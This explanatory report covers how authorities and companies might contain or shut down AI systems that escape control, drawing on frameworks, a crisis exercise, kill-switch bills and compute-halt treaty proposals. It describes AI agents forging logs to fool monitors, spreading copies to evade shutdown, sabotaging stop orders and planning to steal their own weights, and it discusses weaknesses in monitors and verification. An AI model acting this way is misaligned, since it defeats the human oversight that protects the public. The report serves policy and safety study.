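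The right method depends on whether the incident is an accident or the AI is working against people. In an accident, many AI systems might react to one another too fast for anybody to intervene, as trading programs sometimes do in a stock market crash. Gruetzemacher recommends handling this with circuit-breakers, which automatically separate the systems and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading after a sharp fall, and nuclear reactors shut down when they leave their safe operating range.

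An adversary would adapt to an automatic measure and wait for the reset. Against an adversary, Gruetzemacher recommends a ladder of increasingly severe measures, each authorised at a higher level of government. The authorities keep each measure in place until they have confirmed that the threat is gone. The framework has three classes of severity:

| Class | Scale | Measures against an adversary | Circuit-breakers for an accident |
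|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | up to a single site | closer monitoring, isolating systems, counter-AI | automatic off switches, human checkpoints |
| 1 | parts of the critical infrastructure | shutting down networks and AI computing | emergency shutdown orders, dividing up national networks |
| 2 | widespread emergency shutdown | cutting off power and production, despite catastrophic harm | shutdowns across several countries at once |

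Gruetzemacher expects most incidents to involve either one data centre or a great many. An AI that has spread beyond one has probably spread widely, so the authorities may have to jump from a response that does little harm to one that does a great deal. Class 1 measures also rely on the AI needing infrastructure that the authorities can control, which may not be the case if the AI has moved to people's own devices. Class 2 measures could deprive billions of people of medical care, food and water. Gruetzemacher generally opposes triggering them automatically, because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe.

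Gruetzemacher proposes using a class of measures once the damage from the incident is about as large as the damage the measures would do. That is sensible for an incident that grows slowly. But if the number of copies of the AI doubles every few days, the authorities will face far more copies by the time the damage reaches that level. They would do better to compare the damage the measures would do with the damage they expect if they wait, even though the expected damage is harder to estimate.

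Neutralisation matters because containment does not last by itself. A hostile AI might leave dormant copies on ordinary devices. If the authorities lifted the restrictions without removing these copies, the AI could start running again, and it might have learned from its first attempt.

Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode" while people check them. Hunter/killer AI, which cannot immediately cut the hostile AI off from what it needs, would be more useful at this stage than during containment. The surest method would be to keep some restrictions in place indefinitely or to replace the network and computing equipment. Gruetzemacher doubts that any government would choose this unless the damage had been close to existential. If the AI showed no activity for a long time, people would be tempted to reconnect, but nobody could be certain whether it was gone or only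 inactive.

The framework does not cover how to detect an incident or verify what is happening. It also does not work out how countries would coordinate, although Gruetzemacher acknowledges that no country could manage a widespread incident without cooperating with others or violating their sovereignty. These gaps are serious because the choice between a circuit-breaker and escalation depends on knowing what kind of incident it is.

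### What a crisis exercise found

RAND has tested how officials might make that judgement. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which players acted as senior national security advisers to the American president. Across the four runs, 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and most of the others were analysts.

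In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for further moves, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so blaming the wrong culprit could make the real problem worse.

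The players did identify a few steps that would make sense whoever was to blame. These were strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, planning how to disable dangerous robots, and isolating data centres that might be compromised, which is a limited form of pulling the plug.

However, the players thought the government was poorly equipped to shut down some systems while leaving others running. It would need to know which systems were in use and get help from the companies that made or operated them, some of which were abroad. The players also wanted a response plan and a back channel to China about rogue AI in place before any crisis.

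Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once the AI had spread so far. Their view is weak evidence about a real incident, because Smith and colleagues wrote the wide spread into the scenario. The finding about attribution is more convincing, because the players reached it while the cause was still undetermined.

### Preparation or prevention

Gruetzemacher argues that preparation could make it possible to recover from some incidents that would otherwise be irrecoverable, though they would still be very damaging. If people built systems around physical and mathematical limits that the AI cannot get past, they would not have to outsmart it. For example, robots could stop working unless people regularly renewed their authorisation, and power stations could have manual shutdown controls that no software can override. The "pull the plug" argument assumes that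 people control the electricity supply, and measures like these would help them keep that control.

Preparation could also make leaders more willing to act. A president who knows that hospitals have backup power and people will still have food can order a severe shutdown earlier. Gruetzemacher adds that strengthening infrastructure is politically easier than slowing down AI development. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that defences able to stop even a superintelligent system would also protect against people who use AI to do harm. That would include people using open-weight models.

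The case for relying on prevention is that nobody has shown such defences would work. Vermeer's most promising tool does not exist yet, and the two better understood ones would do great harm without removing the AI. Vermeer reasons that if there is no way to stop such an AI, people must make sure they never need to. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that containment may fail if the AI gains control of significant resources before anybody detects it.

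Preventing the spread is also difficult. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic once treated the ability to self-replicate as a threshold for stronger safeguards, but had dropped it by 2026. OpenAI had moved it to a research category that no longer holds up releases. Anybody can also run an open-weight model without the developer's safeguards. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices*, Zhou and Freeman therefore recommend making systems harder to take over and preparing for a world in which self-copying AI is "here to stay".

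How much preparation can achieve probably depends on how capable the AI is. Good preparation could keep the damage from a large number of fairly weak copies tolerable even if some survived, as happened with the Conficker worm. No published plan gives much reason for confidence about stopping a very capable system that had already embedded itself in the world's infrastructure, so the main defence would have to be preventing it from spreading in the first place.

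Preparation would be most valuable in the first hours or days. Gruetzemacher describes a short window in which a capable AI has escaped control but still depends on a few identifiable machines. Cutting off those machines could end the incident, but somebody would have to decide quickly. In July 2025, Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. OpenAI later set such a threshold with its 30-minute rule, but the rule covers only its own systems.

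## Who can order a shutdown, and what it would cost

OpenAI's staff can pause OpenAI's own agents, but the machines that need to be switched off in an incident may belong to someone else. If the owner refused, a government would have to order the shutdown. In late 2026, neither the American nor the British government had a clear legal power to do that quickly.

### Six steps from monitoring to the power supply

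Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, examine how American authorities could stop a system that had escaped control. The paper, which Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab published in October, arranges the possible responses as a ladder:

| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | developer, or the firm using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
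| 2. Voluntarily cut its network access and credentials | developer, cloud provider | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, out of reach or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | network carriers, internet exchanges, data-centre landlords | There are many connections and one missed link is a problem; the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
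| 6. Disconnect the site from the grid | utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Cutting the power comes last because it is the most disruptive and least precise step. Many companies may rent space in the same building, and all would lose power.

The authorities would need the last step only if the others failed, and Colgan and colleagues describe four ways that could happen. The developer might be unwilling to act, or unable to. The system might have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it. Or people might not agree quickly enough that they had lost control. A capable hostile system could cause all four by deceiving or threatening the people in charge, so they could happen together without coincidence.

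The paper gives the example of a mid-sized firm that licenses a closed frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent on rented machines in a shared data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and extracts payments that it labels consulting fees. It creates new credentials through the firm's billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. The model's developer can't stop the agent, because the licence gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or its hardware. The firm's monitoring doesn't detect the attacks, because the agent supplies false logs.

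Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state authorities could lawfully cut the power to a system like this fast enough. They list five ways an order could fail, including the difficulty of finding the building, its backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. Federal emergency powers over electricity exist mainly to keep it flowing. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, for example, lets the energy secretary order power stations to run and utilities to deliver power in an emergency, but Congress did not write it to cut off a customer with dangerous software.

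If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, the realistic route would be for a judge to order the data centre's operator to switch off the rented machines. Backup power would then not keep them running. American courts can issue urgent orders within a day, but somebody has to bring them evidence and identify the right building.

All of this assumes that the agent cannot quickly move elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues accept that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if the agent can set itself up on other computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order. They also leave aside the gravest emergencies, in which officials might disregard the legal obstacles. That leaves a middle range of incidents, which may be narrow. An agent with access to hundreds of organisations could move to many other computers, although the weights of a large model are hard to copy out unnoticed.

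### The AI Kill Switch Act

Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. The criticism is slightly overstated for the main federal bill, which at least requires companies to have the means to do so. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 (Office of Congressman Ted W. Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

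The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that offer an AI system to others as a service and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The system must also have been developed using computing worth more than $100 million at market prices. The Act would require these companies to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down entirely.

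The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after a "covered incident", having consulted the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Any of these would count:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- a system hiding an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
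- a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. A request for reconsideration would not suspend the order. The department would check compliance by audit or inspection and could fine a company up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order.

The fine comes to $7.3 billion a year. A company that only just met the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day and could not pay it for long, but a company with much more than $7.3 billion in revenue might be able to pay it and carry on. The department could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court, and few companies would openly defy a judge.

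A company that received an order would have to preserve the system's weights and records, which investigators would need. The Act can therefore stop a running system, but it does not permanently withdraw the model.

The Act would probably not have helped in the Brown University example. The mid-sized firm is unlikely to earn $500 million from its agent, the developer has no control over it, and the definition of a covered company leaves out the data centre's landlord. The department could change the definitions, which the bill requires it to update every year. The $100 million threshold would also miss more models as training gets cheaper. In the earlier worked example, repeating the Grok 4 training run after two years of software improvements cost about $27 million.

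Incidents during structured testing don't count either. OpenAI might have been able to argue that this exclusion covered the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal evaluation. The government could have replied that the test was no longer controlled once the agents had escaped from it.

The bill was in committee in late August, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. It would need President Trump's approval unless two-thirds of both houses supported it. In September Trump was urging American companies to keep advancing to stay ahead of China, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). Even if the bill passed, the power would belong to a secretary whom the president can dismiss, so a president who thought the danger was a hoax could leave it unused.

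### California's second attempt

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed a similar duty. Developers of certain powerful models would have had to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The duty covered training and copies the developer controlled, so it would not have applied to copies that other people had downloaded. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security.

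Newsom returned to the idea on 18 September 2026 with an executive order. It gave officials until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, but did not require anyone to build a switch. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026), Newsom also wanted an independent organisation to continually verify that any switch worked.

*California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (UA.News, 2026) describes a report that recommends allowing state officials to halt a model immediately, but only with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect before court review, though the developer could ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed.

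The shutdown power would apply when a company refused to contain its own system, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Developers would have to show in advance that they could shut down their models. They would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, instead of the 15 days that California now allows and the federal bill would allow.

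The shorter deadline may be the most useful change, because officials can't stop something they haven't heard about. If copies of an AI doubled every four days, as in the earlier example, there would be about 13 times as many after 15 days but only 1.4 times as many after 48 hours.

Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) mentions a further proposal, a power to cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors. Such a cap would slow progress but would not affect a system already running.

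None of these recommendations is binding. California does not yet have the proposed shutdown power, and legislators could introduce a bill when they returned on 7 December. An order from the state could affect services worldwide, because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there and can switch off their own services in any country.

### Britain's refusal

British politicians proposed adding a last-resort shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Labour MP Alex Sobel's version, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (UK Parliament, 2026), had supporters from several parties. It would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system inside it, if AI had contributed to a security breach or operational failure that posed a catastrophic risk.

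Much of Sobel's text deals with carrying out the decision, the part Colgan and colleagues find missing elsewhere. Operators would have to install the necessary equipment, provide a secure channel for the minister's orders and hold regular emergency exercises. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days. If officials took direct action, such as closing premises, the operator could go to the High Court, which could order compensation.

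In September the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones tabled a similar amendment in the House of Lords. On 11 September the government said it opposed the amendment, arguing that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing them (LBC, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*, 2026). Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, quotes the blunter objection that a country with a switch would still be at the mercy of systems created in the United States.

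This objection is sound if the aim is to remove a capability from the world or halt AI progress, since one medium-sized country can do neither. It is much weaker against Sobel's amendment, which describes a power to stop a particular system in a British data centre.

*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the government later sought different powers, tabling a clause in October that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise those that refused. Smith objects that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and already gets some of them late. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, made the opposite complaint about separate pledges from the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, finding "no new regulatory power" in them, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

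The European Union relies more on continuous supervision. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess risks and report serious incidents, but it does not mention a kill switch, as an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot points out in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*. However, Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 14, which does not yet apply, requires that people overseeing a high-risk system can interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

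### What companies say they can do

A company can stop its own system without needing a law. Jack Clark has said that most large laboratories already have ways to pull the plug. This is plausible for models on machines they own or rent, because anyone who runs an online service can take it offline. According to Axios, OpenAI eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would work without waiting for a member of staff to act.

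It is less clear how well company safeguards would hold up against a determined opponent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's AI monitors and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, only some of which have since been fixed. This supports Clark's suggestion that a third party should verify the switch.

Independent auditors also have something to lose if a test goes badly. Rif Saurous of METR told California senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories in order to keep working with them, CalMatters reports. The California panel therefore suggests that the state might assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire their own.

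Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, sets rules for the model's own behaviour. It ranks human control above capability and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and they must fail at a task if they can only complete it by working around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training. Such a code gives developers a clear standard to train and test for, but operators would still need another way to stop a model that did not meet it.

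### Whether a company would use its switch

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would kill everyone, doubt that having a switch is enough. They write in *Can we just pull the plug?*, part of the book's online material, that AI runs in corporate data centres and that "it's hard to get companies to turn off their revenue streams."

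As evidence, Yudkowsky and Soares cite how companies have responded to warning signs. Companies have repeatedly seen models plan to steal their own weights, but did not take the models offline. Each time, the company found a reason to dismiss the incident, such as that the AI was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was contrived. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if this continues, only the AI's lack of ability will prevent an escape, and a company might not notice when that changes. They add that a smarter-than-human AI would hide its plans until it was too late to respond.

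Some of the companies' reasons were probably good. A model that plans a theft in an artificial test, with no way to carry it out, is not an emergency, and a company that shut down after every such result could not keep a service running. Companies have also given up revenue for safety. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because of what it could do. But holding back a new product is easier than withdrawing one that customers already use.

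A company may be unwilling to order a worthwhile shutdown even if nobody there is reckless. Suppose its service earns $50 million a day, and customers would lose another $100 million for each day without it. An alarm has a 1% chance of being real, and if it is, another day of operation will cause $20 billion of damage. The expected damage is $200 million, more than the $150 million total cost of stopping for a day. But if the company expects to pay only a tenth of any damage, its own expected loss from continuing is $20 million, less than the $50 million it would lose by stopping.

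Fines, lawsuits and the threat of a state order change that calculation. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, seeking to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. If such suits succeed, developers will have more reason to stop early. Lawsuits would help much less against a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for.

### What customers would lose

How badly a shutdown would affect customers depends on what they use AI for and whether they can still work without it. A doctor who uses AI to write notes can go back to typing them. But if a hospital relies on AI to sort urgent scans from routine ones and no longer has enough staff to do it by hand, patients will wait longer and some may come to harm.

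In a shutdown, a bank that uses an outside company's model to check payments for fraud would have to let payments through unchecked or delay them. Many software products would lose features that rely on sending users' requests to another company's model. Programmers who depend on AI to write code would lose that help just when they needed to repair other affected systems.

The ThoughtSpot executive writes in TechRadar that large organisations run thousands of models, agents and outside services on shared infrastructure, so stopping all of them because one agent misbehaves could do more damage than the agent. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) notes the federal bill raises concerns about business continuity.

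An ordinary software failure gives some idea of the disruption a shutdown could cause. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. A developer could restart a hosted AI model far more easily, because the model runs on servers the developer owns or rents. But a shutdown order might last for days, and customers would be just as unprepared.

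The AI Kill Switch Act would require the department, when writing its rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether companies should be able to move customers to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version could run on the same servers and would preserve most of the service. Switching to it would be unsafe if it had the same fault, or if the fault were in the software around the model.

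### False alarms and false orders

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when real incidents are rare. Suppose a company's monitor checks a million agent sessions a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000. That makes 100 false alarms a day, or about 3,000 a month. If one dangerous incident happens each month and the monitor catches it, about one alarm in 3,000 is real. A company could pause 100 sessions a day while somebody looked into them, but it could not shut down the whole service that often.

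A shutdown switch is also a target for attackers. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a compulsory switch would cause a disaster. That seems exaggerated for a switch that affects one company's service, but anyone who could issue a convincing order could cut off every hospital and bank that relied on that service. Some models obeyed fake stop requests in Biyani and colleagues' tests, which is a small version of this problem.

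A shutdown mechanism becomes more dangerous as it controls more machines. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from CNAS for AI chips that run only with valid authorisation. Whoever issued the authorisations would control an enormous number of machines. CNAS says existing versions of this technology would need better protection against sophisticated attempts to bypass it.

A genuine shutdown order can be an abuse of power too. An expert quoted in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* warns that if too few people can disable a model, they may do so for political or commercial ends, but if too many have to agree, the power becomes useless when it is needed. The Californian and federal proposals both address this by letting officials act first and courts review the decision afterwards.

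Colgan and colleagues point out that a hostile AI might also compromise the computers that carry a shutdown order. The shutdown switch should therefore be separate from the systems it controls. A switch that can only stop a model is also safer, because an attacker who took control of it could interrupt the service but not direct the AI.

### The case for partial, rehearsed and reversible stops

Most of these costs come from stopping everything at once, without practice, for an unknown length of time. A company can avoid many of them by starting with a more limited measure. The federal bill lists options such as slowing a model down, limiting its computing power, disabling one of its abilities and suspending it. The ThoughtSpot executive recommends knowing exactly which credentials and network paths an agent can use, so that staff can revoke its access to one system without affecting anything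 else.

The executive cites two recent incidents as evidence. In one, a faulty setup gave several of Anthropic's models access to real systems during tests that were supposed to be isolated. In the other, more than 2,000 malicious packages appeared on RubyGems, a library of shared software, and researchers blamed a group of OpenAI agents. The executive argues that no emergency shutdown power would have prevented either incident. That is probably true, but such a power is meant to end incidents, and stopping the agents after the first hundred packages would have spared RubyGems most of the trouble.

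Short stops can be worthwhile on much weaker evidence than long ones. In the earlier example, a day without the service cost $150 million in total and the possible damage was $20 billion, so a day-long stop was worthwhile only if the chance of a real incident was above 0.75%. An hour's pause costs about $6 million. If an hour is enough to find out whether the alarm is false, the pause is worthwhile when the chance of a real incident is above about 0.03%.

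Rehearsing a shutdown would show whether it works and whom it harms. Hospitals test their emergency generators regularly because a generator left idle for years may not start. If an AI company switched each of its main services to a fallback for one hour every three months, customers would be without the normal service for less than 0.05% of the year. Staff might find an agent still running on credentials that nobody had recorded. A bank might find that its payments stop when the normal service does, but the service would be back within the hour.

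Officials have less reason to hesitate if they know they can undo a stop. A mistaken order would harm the developer far less because of the duty to preserve the weights, and it would harm customers far less under California's proposal to lift orders once the danger has passed.

Gradual measures have a serious weakness against a hostile system, which may treat the first restriction as a warning and use the time to spread or hide. If there is good evidence that an AI is working against its operators, they would do better to stop all of it at once and accept the losses. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls faster ways to shut down data centres at best "a minor palliative" if AI gains power so quickly that people fail to notice in time.

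A reversible shutdown also creates pressure to restart too early. While a service is down, its owner loses money, customers complain, and competitors offer them an alternative. Under Sobel's amendment, a data centre would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before it could resume operations. That would delay the restart, but somebody would still have to judge whether those steps were enough.

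## Closing AI computing worldwide: treaties, bans and threats of force

A shutdown order of the kind that California and Britain have discussed would stop one system in one place after something had gone wrong. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to work together to close or limit AI computing in every country before any emergency, so that nobody trains a more capable system until people know how to control it. Most of them are worried about superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at nearly all mental work.

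### What a worldwide halt would require

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list 35 measures that governments could use in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which campaigns for a halt. They rate 15 of the measures as technically ready, 12 as needing significant work, and 8 as lacking a working prototype. Some of the technically ready measures, such as closing chip factories, may still be politically out of reach.

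Governments would have to locate the chips before they could inspect them or switch them off. Manufacturers' sales records show where most new chips went, and inspectors can count them on site. Barnett and colleagues also suggest moving AI chips into a small number of registered data centres, which would take more work but make later checks easier.

Governments would then have to control what the chips do. They could cap the computing used in any one training run and watch large sites for violations. Barnett and colleagues consider this kind of monitoring feasible now. They give low ratings to monitoring personal computers and to controls that rely on software or special chip features.

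A halt also has to limit the spread of models. Governments could immediately forbid the open release of dangerous models, but would find it harder to protect closed weights and training methods from foreign spies. None of the listed measures would recover copies of a model like Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded.

How much AI computing governments would have to restrict depends on what developers have already built. If no dangerous model exists yet, restricting training may be enough. If one does exist, governments also have to restrict inference and the later stages of training, which need far fewer chips and so could happen at many more sites.

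Barnett and colleagues consider it technically fairly straightforward to shut down AI in an emergency if it runs only in data centres. Once it has spread widely across personal computers, they are unsure whether anybody could shut it down. Their options then include shutting off parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic pulses, which Vermeer expected to do enormous harm. They therefore argue for acting early, since controls on large sites intrude on people much less than controls on home computers. They hope to exempt personal computers, but the exemption works only while dangerous models have not spread and dangerous work still takes a lot of computing.

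### How countries could check on each other

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that large data centres hold about 99% of the computing useful for AI progress. Their owners could declare them and let inspectors in. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the interview, put the initial cost of verification hardware at less than $10 billion, which is small for an industry of this size.

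The remaining 1% still matters. If the world has about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, 1% is 500,000. A country that gathered them in one place could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about a month.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that a well-funded government will try to cheat. It recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on finding secret data centres, partly because that government could spread one training run over many smaller sites. Even a site with 5,000 chips might need monitoring.

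| Check | What it can show | What could defeat it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | how many declared chips a site holds | chips that nobody declared | usable now |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | secret sites, false records | fear, or very few people knowing | usable now |
| Power draw | whether a site is running | work disguised as something else | good for closed sites, doubtful for working ones |
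| Slow outside connections | that a group of chips cannot join a large training run | hidden links, training methods that exchange less data | needs small changes to existing technology |
| Repeating part of a declared job | whether the chips did what the log says | no computer that both sides trust | needs development |
| Location signals from chips | roughly where a chip is | theft of the chip's secret key | needs more secure chips |
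| Chip licences | that a chip stops without permission | tampering | needs development |

Inspection is the surest check on declared chips, but it cannot reveal hidden ones. Kokotajlo points out that smuggling could ruin an agreement both sides wanted. If China did not know where its own smuggled chips were, it could not prove to the United States that it had no secret project.

A complete closure is much easier to verify than a limit on use. A closed gigawatt site uses almost no electricity, and a rival can confirm this with satellite images of its cooling equipment. If the site is allowed to run existing models but not train new ones, inspectors have to tell the two activities apart from the pattern of power use. Scher and Thiergart think this is probably difficult when a government tries to disguise its work, though it would be easier if inspectors could briefly see the code.

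A chip can show where it is by answering coded messages from servers around the world. If a server receives the reply within five milliseconds of sending its message, the chip is no more than about 750 kilometres away, because nothing travels faster than light. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could answer from another machine and move the chip elsewhere.

Slow connections between groups of chips hinder training much more than inference. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to the outside. At one megabyte a second, the group could send out text for a great many users. But if it joined a larger training run for a model with a trillion weights, one exchange of 4-bit updates would take nearly six days. The group could still train a model by itself, but in a year 128 H100s would complete only about a three-hundredth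 of the Grok 4 training run.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes chip licences in its design for a "Compute Pause Button". With offline licensing, a chip does a set amount of work and then stops until it receives a new permit. In principle this gives more certainty than any inspection, because the chip enforces the rule itself, but tens of millions of chips are already in use without it. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In July 2025 Barnett and colleagues still gave such hardware their lowest rating.

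Scher and Thiergart conclude that countries could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, if they had the political will and let inspectors into their data centres. Most methods that would protect commercial and military secrets need years of research, so governments would have to reveal more under a hurried agreement than under a well-prepared one.

### Why a fixed limit gets weaker

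A treaty needs a number that inspectors can check, and proposals often use 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run. But the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling, so a run that stays within the limit produces a better model each year. Suppose a treaty set the limit at 10²⁵ FLOP today, a fiftieth of what xAI used for Grok 4:

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Time until a legal run could match Grok 4 | Limit that would be as strict five years later | Time for one server with eight H100s to reach that limit |
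|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5.6 years | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 3 years |
| 3 times | 3.6 years | 4 × 10²² FLOP | 5 months |
| 6 times | 2.2 years | 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP | 5 days |

Even at the lower rates, which are more plausible during a halt, monitoring under a treaty might have to expand from a few hundred large sites to individual servers within five years.

Al Ramiah and colleagues recognise the problem and want an expert panel to revise the limit regularly. The panel would lower it whenever a model reached a given score with less computing than earlier models. This works for published progress, but the panel would not know about a better method that a secret project had found.

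The other remedy is to restrict the research. Barnett and colleagues suggest banning work on more efficient training and tracking leading researchers, including where they live and whom they work for. Governments have monitored nuclear scientists similarly. However, thousands of people in many countries understand how to train AI, and a new idea may need only a few pages of mathematics. Such a ban would be easier to enforce against experiments at large sites than against theoretical work, and it would put much more ordinary scientific work under surveillance than a limit on chips would.

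Whether a halt on computing is enough depends heavily on how long it must last. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 proposal that Barnett and colleagues assess, aims to prevent superintelligence for two decades. If the computing needed for a given AI capability halved every year for that long, it would fall about a millionfold, and one H100 could do the equivalent of today's 10²⁵ FLOP in about seven hours. No one knows whether efficiency can improve that far. If it can, a halt would give people time to solve the underlying problem but would not solve it.

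### Yudkowsky's call for a halt backed by force

Yudkowsky argued in Time magazine in March 2023 that governments should shut down all large clusters of AI chips and all large training runs, with no exceptions for militaries. They would track every AI chip sold and cap the computing power anyone could use for training. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs.

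Critics replied that a nuclear power would not give in to such a threat. If China ordered the United States to close OpenAI within six months or face air strikes on Silicon Valley, Americans would refuse, partly because giving in would invite further demands. They would probably speed up their AI work and move it somewhere safer. China would then have to back down or risk nuclear war. A hostile AI might want such a war and could try to start one by planting false evidence of a secret data centre.

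The critics also argue that a world worried enough to consider air strikes would have better options, such as cutting off a country's supply of chips, imposing sanctions or spending enormous sums on making AI safe.

Yudkowsky answered that he had not proposed nuclear strikes on data centres or the first use of nuclear weapons against countries that refused to sign. His defenders add that he was describing how to enforce a treaty, and that laws and treaties ultimately depend on force. The claim about force is too broad, since countries enforce most treaties with trade measures or by withdrawing their own cooperation. But the distinction between a treaty and an ultimatum is important, because if the United States, China and Russia had all signed, a strike on a small country's data centre would carry little risk of nuclear war. The objection applies fully if one of the three stays out.

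Much of the disagreement comes from different estimates of the danger. Someone who thinks a rogue training run would almost certainly kill everyone will accept a 5% risk of nuclear war to stop it, while someone who puts the danger at 1% will not.

Training advanced AI takes less computing power as methods improve. Yudkowsky's proposal deals with this better than most, because he wanted to lower the ceiling on computing power over the years to compensate. But a lower ceiling makes the threat of force less practical. Iran's attacks on Amazon's sites showed that a state can hit large data centres with drones, but no air force could police a limit so low that a single rack of servers might break it.

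### Stopping chip production

A halt could instead target chip factories. Barnett and colleagues propose a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. Only a few dozen advanced factories matter, they are too large to hide, and rivals can tell from satellite images and electricity use whether one is running. The moratorium would not require inspecting what existing chips are doing. Barnett and colleagues also say that one country might impose it alone as a last resort.

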